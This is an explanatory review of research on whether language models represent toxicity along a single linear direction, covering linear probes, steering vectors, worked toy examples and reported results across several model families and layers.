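# Is toxicity linearly represented in language models? How the answer varies with model family and depth

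## What it means for toxicity to be linearly represented

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. To do so, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, and researchers study these numbers to find out what information about the text they encode. Some researchers look for toxicity, meaning rude, hateful, threatening or obscene language, because developers want models that write less of it and large labelled collections of it are available.

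Many researchers describe toxicity as a direction. In their account, the list of numbers that represents a text inside the model is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and toxic texts lie further along one direction than harmless ones. If they are right, a very simple classifier can detect toxicity inside the model, and adding or subtracting that direction can increase or reduce it. Other researchers find several directions, which change from one layer of the network to the next, or a pattern that no flat boundary can capture. The disagreement is partly about the models and partly due to different studies using "toxicity" and "linear" to mean different things.

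The space in question is usually the residual stream. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has one vector that runs through the whole network. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector:

x_(l+1) = x_l + Attn(x_l) + MLP(x_l)

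Here x_l is the vector as it enters layer l. The formula is slightly simplified, because in most models the MLP takes its input after attention has added to the stream, and each block rescales its input first. Blocks add to the vector and never overwrite it, though a block can cancel something already there by adding its negative. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can run the same test for toxicity at each depth and compare the results.

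### What the studies count as toxic

Most toxicity labels trace back to Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In 2017 it launched Perspective API, a free service that gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. It also released collections of online comments labeled by human raters and ran public competitions on them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that toxicity benchmarks usually adopt the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data, so agreement between a benchmark and Perspective is weak evidence that either measures toxicity correctly.

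RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings, supplies the text for much of the work on model internals. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by scoring sentences from a large corpus of English web text with Perspective and sampling 25,000 from each of four equal score bands, because a random sample would contain little toxic text. They then cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. An opening counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5, and about 22,000 do. This cut-off turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no label, so openings that score 0.48 and 0.52 fall into opposite classes, although a classifier that confuses them has made only a small mistake.

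Three of the researchers also judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2-generated texts by hand. Their pairwise agreement with Perspective was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the generated texts. A classifier that matches Perspective more closely than people do has learned some of the ways Perspective's scores differ from human judgments, along with whatever people mean by toxicity.

The labels have also changed, because Jigsaw retrained its model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a later rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the toxic class. Two studies that use this dataset may therefore have trained on quite different labels. Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability of toxicity, since Jigsaw calibrated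 it. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration used an artificial half-toxic, half-clean sample, which resembles no real corpus. They also found that the public definition requires text to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while raters could apply the label for either one.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and February 2026 as the end of new usage requests, so in October 2026 only existing users can still score text. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun a Perspective-based experiment on new model outputs. Stored scores will remain, including a release by Hartmann and colleagues that covers 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

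Perspective returns several scores, and some studies use the more specific ones. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam et al., 2025) uses six: general toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity, threat and sexually explicit language. It also separates the toxicity of the text a model receives from the toxicity of the text it writes, and looks for each in the activations. "The model represents toxicity" can therefore mean either that its activations reflect an insult in the prompt or that they predict an insult in the reply.

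Researchers also conflate toxicity with harmfulness and refusal. A request is harmful if fulfilling it would cause harm. A polite question about how to culture a dangerous pathogen is harmful but not toxic, while an obscenity-filled request for a pancake recipe is toxic but harmless. Refusal is the act of declining a request, which is different from an internal signal that the request is harmful. A model may decline an innocent question because it contains the word "kill", or answer a harmful one even though its activations clearly mark it as harmful. A direction that separates declined requests from answered ones is evidence about refusal, and testing whether it is related to toxic language takes a separate experiment.

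### Three claims under one name

The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that models store concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025, and found that the definitions do not agree. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly calls it "not one hypothesis but a family".

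*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the usual formal reference. It starts from pairs of words that differ in a single respect, such as king and queen, and distinguishes three possible meanings of "linear". On the subspace reading, the differences within all pairs that differ in the same respect point the same way. On the measurement reading, a linear classifier can recover the concept. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

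For toxicity, these become three claims. The reading claim is that a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, can distinguish toxic text from other text. The steering claim is that moving the activations along one direction changes how toxic the model's output is. The dimension claim is that toxicity takes up a single dimension, so a text's position along one line captures everything the model represents about its toxicity.

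Park and colleagues prove that the three readings fit together under certain conditions, and the start of the argument is short. A model gives the next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the vector for the context at the very end of the network and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. Take the ratio for two candidate words and the normalising term cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

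If the differences from male to female word vectors all point along one direction, the log-odds of "female" are a weighted sum of the context vector's entries, with that direction as the weights. So the subspace reading implies the measurement reading. For intervention, the added vector must raise the odds of the target concept and have a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of it. In ordinary geometry, this vector differs from the one that reads the concept. Park and colleagues compute it by multiplying the reading vector by the inverse covariance of the word vectors. The best direction for detecting a concept is therefore not necessarily the best one for changing it, even when the concept is perfectly linear in all these senses.

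"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts, such as verb endings, capital cities and translation pairs, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. All of them showed a common direction except the relation between a thing and its parts. Toxicity was not included, and it would be hard to test this way because replacing "idiot" with "colleague" changes more than the rudeness, and many contemptuous sentences contain no rude word to replace.

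The proof also covers only the last layer. Park and colleagues say they do not deal with intermediate activations, but later papers often cite them to support work on those activations. Lee and colleagues point out that theory predicts linear structure at the end of the network, while experiments tend to find it most clearly in the middle, and that this mismatch has no settled explanation.

Outside those conditions, one claim can hold while another fails. A probe may read toxicity from activations that no later layer uses, so the reading claim holds and the steering claim fails. Lee and colleagues include this separation in their proposed definition because, they argue, forming a representation and using it are different facts about a model. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes a similar problem in work on images, where linear separability does not guarantee a consistent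 direction for manipulation. Steering can also succeed when the dimension claim is false. If toxicity occupies five directions, pushing along one of them may well change the output, which shows that this direction matters but not that it is the only one.

The best-known case against one-dimensionality in general concerns days and months, not toxicity. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multidimensional structure using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given day.

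A circle needs two dimensions, but the reading claim still holds because a straight line can separate any one day of the week from the other six. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as "linear" in that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space, and non-linear only in that this part has more than one dimension.

Under their definition, a feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A map position can be split into latitude and longitude, so it counts as two one-dimensional features. If a model represented insults along one direction and threats along another, and the two were statistically independent, toxicity would also be two one-dimensional features, not an irreducible feature like the circle of weekdays.

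A linear probe's accuracy also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right 62% to 75% of the time when classifying discs as black or white, but reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. Because the players alternate, a black disc belongs to the current player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, and a weighted sum cannot express that switch. A linear probe for toxicity could likewise score poorly because its labels don't match the distinctions the model has learned. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. A claim that "some" features are linear is very hard to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not being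 one of those features.

### Probes, mean differences and the linearity gap

The most common linear probe is logistic regression. It gives a text with activation vector x_l the toxicity probability

p = σ(w · x_l + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training picks the weights w and the offset b that make the known labels most likely, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe classifies a text as toxic when w · x_l + b is above zero, so its boundary is flat, and w is one candidate for the toxicity direction. Some studies use similar methods. For example, Waldis and colleagues average the activations over all tokens of a text, fit a linear model to the Perspective score instead of a yes-or-no label, and report the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

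The other standard candidate needs no fitting. The difference of means subtracts the average non-toxic activation from the average toxic one:

d_l = mean(x_l over toxic texts) − mean(x_l over non-toxic texts)

Steering replaces x_l with x_l + αd_l while the model generates, and a negative α should make the output less toxic. The vectors w and d_l generally differ. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best probe weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d_l, which gives less weight to directions along which texts vary a lot for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Two papers can therefore report different vectors as "the toxicity direction" for the same layer and data.

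Neither vector reveals whether a flat boundary was the right tool. For that, one trains a non-linear probe as well and takes the linearity gap:

G_l = S_l(best non-linear probe) − S_l(linear probe)

S_l is the score at layer l on held-out texts, the same texts for both probes. The texts must be held out because a model such as Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per token, which gives a linear probe enough freedom to fit almost any labelling of 2,000 training texts. A typical non-linear probe is a small MLP, such as the one with 64 hidden units in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of how 25 models encode words and their endings. A clearly positive gap means that the information is present and the flat boundary misses some of it. A gap near zero is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because an untried non-linear probe might still do better. Li and Subramani found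 a negative gap on average, after subtracting each probe's accuracy on random labels (a control for memorising) from its accuracy on the real ones. They concluded that the MLP's extra flexibility mostly picked up spurious patterns.

Published gaps between nonlinear and linear measures do not always compare two trained probes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a gap of 72 points for capital cities in Gemma-2-2B, where an MLP probe recovered every country and the linear measure recovered only 28%. But the linear measure was the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer and involves no training. It tests whether the answer lies along the directions that produce output words. A trained linear probe can use any direction, so it might have closed much of the gap.

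### A worked example

Suppose that in a hypothetical model, one axis of the residual stream, x, tracks something like register. Half of all texts are benign and sit at 0. The other half are toxic, split equally between crude abuse at +2 and formal contempt at −2.

A linear probe on this axis classifies texts using a single threshold. If the threshold is 1 and everything above it is labeled toxic, the probe correctly classifies the benign texts and the crude abuse but labels the contempt at −2 as benign. It gets 75% of the texts right, and no other threshold does better. The rule "toxic if x² is above 1" gets every text right, so the linearity gap is 25 points.

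It would be larger by some other measures. AUROC, a common score for probes, is the chance that a random toxic text scores above a random benign one. Half the toxic texts lie above 0 and half below, so the AUROC of x is 0.5, no better than guessing, while the AUROC of x² is 1. Logistic regression does not find the 75% threshold because the data are symmetric, so the best-fitting weight is zero and the probe assigns every text a probability of one half. Both classes average 0, so the difference of means, the obvious steering vector, is also zero. Moving activations along the axis by hand has inconsistent effects, because adding 2 moves benign texts to where the crude abuse is and icy contempt to where the benign texts are. Both the reading claim and the steering claim fail, even though all the information about toxicity lies on a single line.

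Now let the MLP in that layer compute

y = relu(x − 1) + relu(−x − 1)

and write the result to a coordinate that was empty until then. The function relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Two neurons are enough, one active above 1 and the other below −1, and both write along the same fixed vector (the literature calls such a vector the neuron's value vector).

| Texts | Share | x | y after the MLP |
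|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Crude abuse | 25% | +2 | 1 |
| Icy contempt | 25% | −2 | 1 |

One layer later, a threshold at y = 0.5 classifies every text correctly, and the gap is zero. The difference of means is now a vector of length 1 along y, and subtracting it from the activations of toxic texts gives them the same y value as benign texts. This may not change the model's output, which also depends on later layers. The coordinate x is still in the stream, because blocks only add to it, and a later block that takes x as input could rebuild the signal.

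A later block could also reverse this by computing the same function of x and writing its negative to y. That would return y to 0 for every text, and a linear probe would perform as it did at first. The model and texts are the same at each of these layers, so whether toxicity is linearly represented depends on the layer as well as the model. A study that probes only one layer can therefore get either answer from the same network, depending on which layer it probes.

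## The case that toxicity is a single direction

Most of the evidence for a single toxicity direction comes from the last layer of the network, where researchers have found one vector that separates toxic text from harmless text. The same vector lines up with toxic words in the model's vocabulary, and the model writes less toxic text when they subtract it. They fitted the vector only to separate the two kinds of text. A probe trained on human-written comments could have picked up some quirk of those comments that has no bearing on what the model itself writes, so the other two results support the case for a single direction.

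### One vector in GPT-2

The argument goes back to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), who studied GPT-2-medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. GPT-2-medium is a small model with 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. They ran 561,808 Jigsaw comments through it, averaged each comment's last-layer residual stream across its tokens, and fitted a linear probe to 90% of these averages. The probe classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly. They took its weight vector, W, as the toxicity direction.

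Next they searched the model for neurons that write along W. The output of an MLP block is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = f(k_i · x)

Here f is a smoothed version of ReLU, k_i is neuron i's key vector, which determines what inputs activate it, and v_i is its value vector. GPT-2-medium has 98,304 of these neurons. Lee and colleagues ranked them by the cosine similarity of v_i to W and kept the top 128. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

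To see what such a neuron does to the model's word choice, let e_w be the output vector of a word w. Adding m_i v_i to the stream multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by exp(m_i e_w · v_i). The product e_w · v_i is the same for every input, so sorting the vocabulary by it shows which words the neuron promotes whenever it is active. (This treats the vector as if later layers did nothing to it, which is only roughly true.)

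The words nearest to W are mostly obscenities. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". The search relied only on a vector fitted to labelled comments, without a list of rude words. Lee and colleagues also took 295 prompts that GPT-2 continues with one particular swear word and tracked that word's probability through the network. The largest increases all came from MLP blocks, which is consistent with these neurons producing the toxic word.

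The steering test used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that draw especially toxic continuations. While the model generated text, Lee and colleagues replaced x with x − αW in the last layer. Average toxicity, scored by Perspective, fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text, rose from 21.7 to 23.56 on Wikipedia articles. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 alone reduced toxicity to 0.305.

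For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This mostly left the toxic value vectors in place but made them less active. The fine-tuned model had a toxicity score of 0.208 and a perplexity of 23.34. Subtracting one vector therefore achieved about 85% of the toxicity reduction from fine-tuning, at nearly the same perplexity.

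The vector can also increase toxicity. Lee and colleagues used the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity as the model continued sentences from Wikipedia, which produced the rejected answers for DPO.

These results are weaker evidence about the model's internal workings than they first appear, because the subtraction comes so late. After the last layer, little remains except the output matrix. Ignoring a final rescaling, subtracting αW changes the log-odds between two candidate words a and b by

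−α W · (e_a − e_b)

which does not depend on the context. The intervention is close to a fixed penalty on each word in the vocabulary, with the largest penalties on the words nearest to W. A model with no unified notion of toxicity would also swear less under such a penalty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 continues "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, and after they subtract neuron 770's vector it continues with "work". In everyday English, calling someone a piece of work is still an insult, but no single word in it is rude.

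### The same recipe in newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and other models might behave differently. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the procedure on GPT-2-medium and three larger base models, with the same comments, the same averaging over tokens and the same 1,199 openings. They scored the output with Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, so their toxicity values are not comparable with the Perspective scores above. They reported perplexity as a logarithm, which makes its rise look small, so the table gives perplexity itself.

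| Model | Probe accuracy | Toxicity before and after steering | Perplexity before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 95.6% | 0.545 → 0.310 | 22 → 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 0.496 → 0.335 | 7 → 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | 0.488 → 0.260 | 100 → 250 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 0.507 → 0.350 | 6 → 9 |

Every probe scores above 91%, rounded to the nearest point, and subtracting its direction lowers toxicity in every model, by 31% to 47%. Yang and colleagues chose α to preserve the quality of the model's language, yet Llama's perplexity doubled. Gemma's rose even more, but I would not put much weight on that row, because its starting value of 100 is suspiciously high for a model that scores about 14 on Wikipedia sentences in other work.

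Stronger steering reduced toxicity only slightly more. Raising α from 3 to 5 for Gemma lowered toxicity from 0.260 to 0.251. Raising it from 5 to 7 for Mistral lowered toxicity from 0.350 to 0.319, while perplexity rose from 9 to 14.

The link to vocabulary also held up, though less cleanly than in GPT-2. The words nearest to Mistral's probe are all obscenities. Gemma's list begins with a fragment of a German word, followed by obscenities, and Llama's top six include "kommen" and two meaningless word pieces. The link is much weaker for individual neurons. Yang and colleagues took the 256 value vectors closest to each probe and counted those with at least one toxic token among their ten nearest tokens. They found 59 in GPT-2, 14 in Mistral, 7 in Llama and 3 in Gemma. In the newer models, then, this method finds no link to toxic words for most of the neurons that write along the toxicity direction.

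Another finding fits the single-direction view better. Some value vectors point almost directly away from the probe, and when Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of several of these, the tokens nearest to the reversed vectors were again swear words. We would expect this if toxicity were a single axis and neurons could write towards either its toxic or its non-toxic end.

Using W as a guide for editing neurons gave the best results. This method sorts neurons by whether their value vectors point towards W or away from it, then changes the activations of 55% of them by 1% each, in the direction that reduces the total along W. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, and perplexity hardly changed, but the continuations overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia text.

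They then replaced W with a vector built without labelled comments, the average embedding of five swear words minus the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". (An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token on input.) The edit still lowered toxicity in all four models, to between 0.239 and 0.318.

If ten words are enough to find a usable direction, the direction does not depend on one particular dataset, but it may mostly be a direction for swearing. In the edit, each neuron adds or removes some of its own value vector, and W determines only the sign of each change, so the activations do not move along a single line.

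### An English probe in other languages

A vector that represented only English swear words should be of little use in Korean or Arabic. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained a probe on English Jigsaw comments in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and selected the 100 value vectors closest to the probe. They measured the activity of the corresponding neurons over the 20 tokens the model generated after toxic English prompts, and 36 of the 100 had a positive average activation.

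Many of these 36 neurons promote words on the same topic in several languages. One favours sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian, among others, and another favours words about propaganda and corruption. The same neurons were also active after toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages tested. When Li and colleagues lowered the activations of all 36, out of 196,608 neurons in the model, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. When they instead raised the activations of four neurons associated with sex, the model continued the neutral opening "I want to" with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

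This is the best evidence that the probe finds something more general than a list of English words, though only for mGPT, the one model in which Li and colleagues studied the neurons. The 36 neurons write 36 different value vectors, and the English probe served only to locate them, so the result is not evidence that a single direction accounts for all toxicity. One of the vectors in their paper promotes ordinary, non-toxic words for women and girls in a dozen languages, so selecting vectors by their closeness to the probe finds topics as well as abuse.

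The probe in their report had 94.31% accuracy on held-out comments. But the data contained 15,294 toxic comments and 144,277 non-toxic ones, so a classifier that always answers "non-toxic" would be right 90.4% of the time. The probe makes about two fifths fewer errors than that classifier, which is useful but much less impressive than 94.31% accuracy sounds.

On a separate test set, the probe's AUROC was 0.862, meaning it incorrectly ranks roughly one in seven pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments. If the 561,808 comments in the GPT-2 study and its four-model extension are similarly unbalanced, Mistral's 91.0% accuracy is barely better than giving every comment the same label. A linear probe can probably still detect toxicity, since an AUROC of 0.862 is far above chance, but accuracy on unbalanced data cannot show that it does so almost perfectly.

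### Adding differences and fitting affine maps

The steering methods with the largest reported effects intervene at many layers and do not use a probe's weights. The simplest adds a multiple of the difference of means, d_l, at each chosen layer. This shifts every text's activations by the same amount, so it can correct only their average. Suppose that on one coordinate of the activations, toxic texts average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, while harmless texts average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 2 gives the toxic texts the right average but leaves them twice as spread out as the harmless ones, so many of them land on values that harmless text rarely produces, and later layers receive input unlike anything from training.

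An affine map multiplies before it shifts:

T(z) = ω ⊙ z + b

The symbol ⊙ means that each coordinate has its own multiplier. In the example, 0.5z − 0.5 gives the toxic texts an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, as required. Plain addition is the special case in which every multiplier is 1 and b = αd_l.

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) fits such maps with a method called LinEAS, using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences. LinEAS trains the maps at all layers together until the toxic sentences produce roughly the same distribution of activation values as the non-toxic ones, comparing each coordinate separately. Because the layers train jointly, the fitting of an early layer's map includes its effects on later layers.

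Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, stay with addition but change what they add. They treat the difference between the two averages as an error to correct, as a thermostat treats the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. With r(k) for the non-toxic average minus the toxic average at layer k, the vector they add is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

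The first term is the usual difference of means. The second accumulates what earlier corrections failed to remove, and the third responds to the change since the previous layer, to prevent overshooting. Together they form a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. Nguyen and colleagues work through the layers in order and measure each r(k) after applying the corrections at earlier layers.

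Both groups tested 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the continuations that a RoBERTa-based classifier flagged as toxic. The starting toxicity rates are low because these openings are a general sample, unlike the 1,199 especially provocative ones above.

| Method and model | Flagged as toxic | Reduction | Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinEAS, Gemma-2-2B | 4.00% → 0.73% | 5.5-fold | 14.79 → 15.46 |
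| LinEAS, Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% → 1.07% | 2.8-fold | 13.67 → 14.10 |
| LinEAS, Qwen-7B | 3.92% → 1.88% | 2.1-fold | 10.67 → 10.83 |
| LinEAS, DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% → 2.30% | 1.9-fold | 8.49 → 8.38 |
| PID, Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% → 0.51% | 8.2-fold | 13.98 → 15.22 |
| PID, Llama-3-8B | 5.80% → 0.72% | 8.1-fold | 9.06 → 9.56 |

Perplexity rose only slightly in every case, and much less than with last-layer steering in Llama. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. The large ratios are imprecise, though. A rate of 0.72% is about seven continuations in a thousand, and the standard deviation for Llama across ten runs was 0.49 points, so the true reduction could easily be 5-fold or well over 10-fold.

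The measured drop in toxicity also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues had a second Llama model assess the same kind of output, and it found that toxicity fell from 13.42% to 2.90% in Gemma (4.6-fold) and from 15.00% to 4.36% in Llama (3.4-fold). The judge flagged about three times as many Gemma continuations as the classifier did before steering, and nearly six times as many after. Perhaps steering removes more of the obvious abuse that the classifier catches than of other toxicity.

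Neither method tests a single direction in the strict sense. For Gemma, LinEAS learns about 240,000 parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as one vector has, and PID steering uses a separate vector at each layer. Rodríguez and colleagues included a stricter test as a baseline, in which they added one difference-of-means vector at the middle layer only. This produced no clear reduction in toxicity in any of the four models, and in Gemma the share of outputs flagged as toxic rose from 4.00% to 4.93%. Adding a vector at every layer reduced that share to 0.80%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 53 to 27, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

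Nguyen and colleagues got much better results from a difference-of-means baseline in the same model. It reduced toxicity from 4.17% to 1.20% and raised perplexity only from 13.98 to 14.60. Estimating the vectors layer by layer, without the integral and derivative terms, reduced toxicity to 0.68%, so differences of means can account for most of the PID result. The two papers probably differ because of settings such as the steering strength and the number of example sentences, so the success or failure of one baseline should not be treated as a fact about the model.

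### Whether the vector carries everything

These experiments support both the reading claim and the steering claim, with reservations. A probe with an AUROC of 0.862 shows that much of the information about toxicity is linearly readable. Steering shows that moving activations along a direction is enough to change the output, provided that the text stays fluent. Fluency matters because gibberish is not toxic. Difference-of-means steering at every layer of DeepSeek-7B left only 0.07% of continuations flagged, but perplexity was above 1,000.

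The claim that toxicity has only one dimension needs more evidence, as a small example shows. Suppose a model represents insults on one axis and threats on another. Half of all texts are harmless and sit at (0, 0), a quarter are insults at (1, 0), and a quarter are threats at (0, 1). A linear probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every text correctly. The difference between the toxic and harmless means is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the probe. Subtracting this difference moves insults to (0.5, −0.5) and threats to (−0.5, 0.5), and the probe then gives both a score of 0, the same as harmless text. This model passes every test so far for a single toxicity direction, although it uses two.

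The natural check is to delete the direction by directional ablation and see whether any information about toxicity remains. For a unit vector r, ablation replaces x with x − r(r · x), which removes the component of x along r. In the example, this leaves harmless texts at (0, 0), insults at (0.5, −0.5) and threats at (−0.5, 0.5). The toxic texts now lie on either side of the harmless ones, as crude abuse and icy contempt did in the earlier example, so the two classes are still distinguishable, but not by a new logistic regression. A researcher who retrained only a linear probe would wrongly conclude that one direction had held all the information, so the check needs a non-linear probe as well.

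Steering results cannot replace this check. Toxicity that remains after a subtraction might lie along other directions, or α might have been too small, since researchers limit it to protect fluency. The Mistral results suggest that a small α is not the whole explanation. Subtracting the probe in the last layer brought toxicity no lower than 0.319, even at the higher α, while a broader version of the neuron edit brought it to 0.038. But the edit acts throughout the network, so the difference could be due to depth as much as to the number of directions.

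The researchers who use a single vector claim less for it than the phrase "the toxicity direction" implies. Lee and colleagues call W an "aggregate" of the relevant signals in GPT-2, which would describe the weights (1, 1) in the example equally well. Yang and colleagues use one probe because it is common practice and lets them sort neurons into consistent groups. They accept that hate speech and abusive language, for instance, may have separate directions.

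## The case that toxicity takes several directions, which change from layer to layer

Many researchers who doubt that toxicity has a single direction still accept that a linear probe can detect it and that adding vectors can change it, but they think one vector is too few. This could be true for two independent reasons. A model might use separate directions for insults and threats within one layer, and the direction that works in layer 5 might be the wrong one for layer 25.

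The idea of a toxic subspace, a flat region spanned by a few directions, goes back at least to *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021). Wang and colleagues removed such a subspace from a model's sentence representations and found almost no toxic representations afterwards. The same subspace also worked on several other toxic text datasets.

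### Separate vectors for insults, threats and slurs

Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, replaced the single last-layer probe in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with five vectors. Four correspond to Jigsaw's labels for insults, identity hate, obscenity and threats. The fifth, "other", comes from 5,707 comments that raters called toxic without assigning any of those labels. The vectors' cosine similarity averages about 0.36 over all pairs, but it varies from pair to pair, with 0.76 for insult and obscenity and only 0.18 for obscenity and threat. Cho and colleagues then lowered the average to about 0.25 by adding a training penalty on overlap.

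Before each new token, the method measures the cosine similarity between the average last-layer activation and each of the five vectors, then subtracts the closest vector. If all five similarities are negative, it subtracts nothing. On the 1,199 provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity fell from 0.415 to 0.089, while a single probe reduced it only to 0.224. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.77 to 18.78, compared with 20.11 for the single probe.

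That loss of fluency is tiny because the method rarely intervenes on Wikipedia text, which is mostly harmless. The number of vectors has little to do with it. When Cho and colleagues made the method subtract a vector even where all cosines were negative, perplexity rose to 21.90, worse than with the single probe, and toxicity was 0.145. Their human evaluation is better evidence of fluency. Four language-processing experts compared continuations of 100 openings and found the steered text about as natural as the unsteered text.

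The next table groups the openings by the category in which each scored highest. It leaves out a further refinement that adjusts the steering strength at each token.

| Category | Jigsaw comments | No steering | Single probe | Five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 8,449 | 0.455 | 0.236 (−48%) | 0.213 (−53%) |
| Insult | 7,877 | 0.378 | 0.202 (−47%) | 0.108 (−71%) |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.465 | 0.315 (−32%) | 0.139 (−70%) |
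| Threat | 478 | 0.534 | 0.313 (−41%) | 0.148 (−72%) |

Cho and colleagues say the single probe failed on identity hate and threats, and they attribute this to the small number of training comments in those categories. Their explanation is plausible. In the earlier example, with insults on one axis and threats on another, Jigsaw's proportions of 7,877 insults to 478 threats would make the difference of means (0.94, 0.06). Subtracting it would remove 94% of the insult signal but only 6% of the threat signal.

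The measured reductions, 47% for insults and 41% for threats, are much closer together. Perhaps the two directions overlap in GPT-2, as their cosine of 0.25 suggests. The scoring may also contribute. Cho and colleagues sorted the openings by category but scored the continuations for general toxicity, so a threat with fewer swear words counts as an improvement. The word "failed" is therefore too strong. Separate vectors helped almost as much for insults as for threats, and scarce data can't explain the result for insults because they are the second-largest category.

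Without the "other" vector, toxicity was 0.274, so the four named categories alone did worse than one general probe. Cho and colleagues infer that human categories miss part of what makes text toxic. The result could also be explained by much of the benefit coming from a general toxicity vector.

### Counting directions without human categories

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for directions without choosing the categories in advance. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) fed a string of profane and derogatory terms through autoencoders for two layers each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They collected the features that responded most strongly or to the most tokens, then discarded irrelevant ones by hand. This left three to eight toxicity features per layer, each with its own vector.

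Just one of these vectors was often enough for steering. In Gemma, subtracting the best feature's vector at layer 10 lowered toxicity to 0.11 at the highest strength, and the output stayed about as fluent as before. In GPT-2 Small, steering with one feature at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero, but by then nearly all the text was incoherent.

The number of toxic features also depends on the autoencoder. Goyal and colleagues compared Gemma dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Steering with the best single feature from the larger dictionary left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best one from the smaller, because a broad feature in the smaller dictionary had split into several narrow ones. Adding all the toxic features in the larger dictionary into one vector reduced the difference to 0.01. The language model was the same in both cases, so the count of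 three to eight features per layer doesn't measure how many directions Gemma uses.

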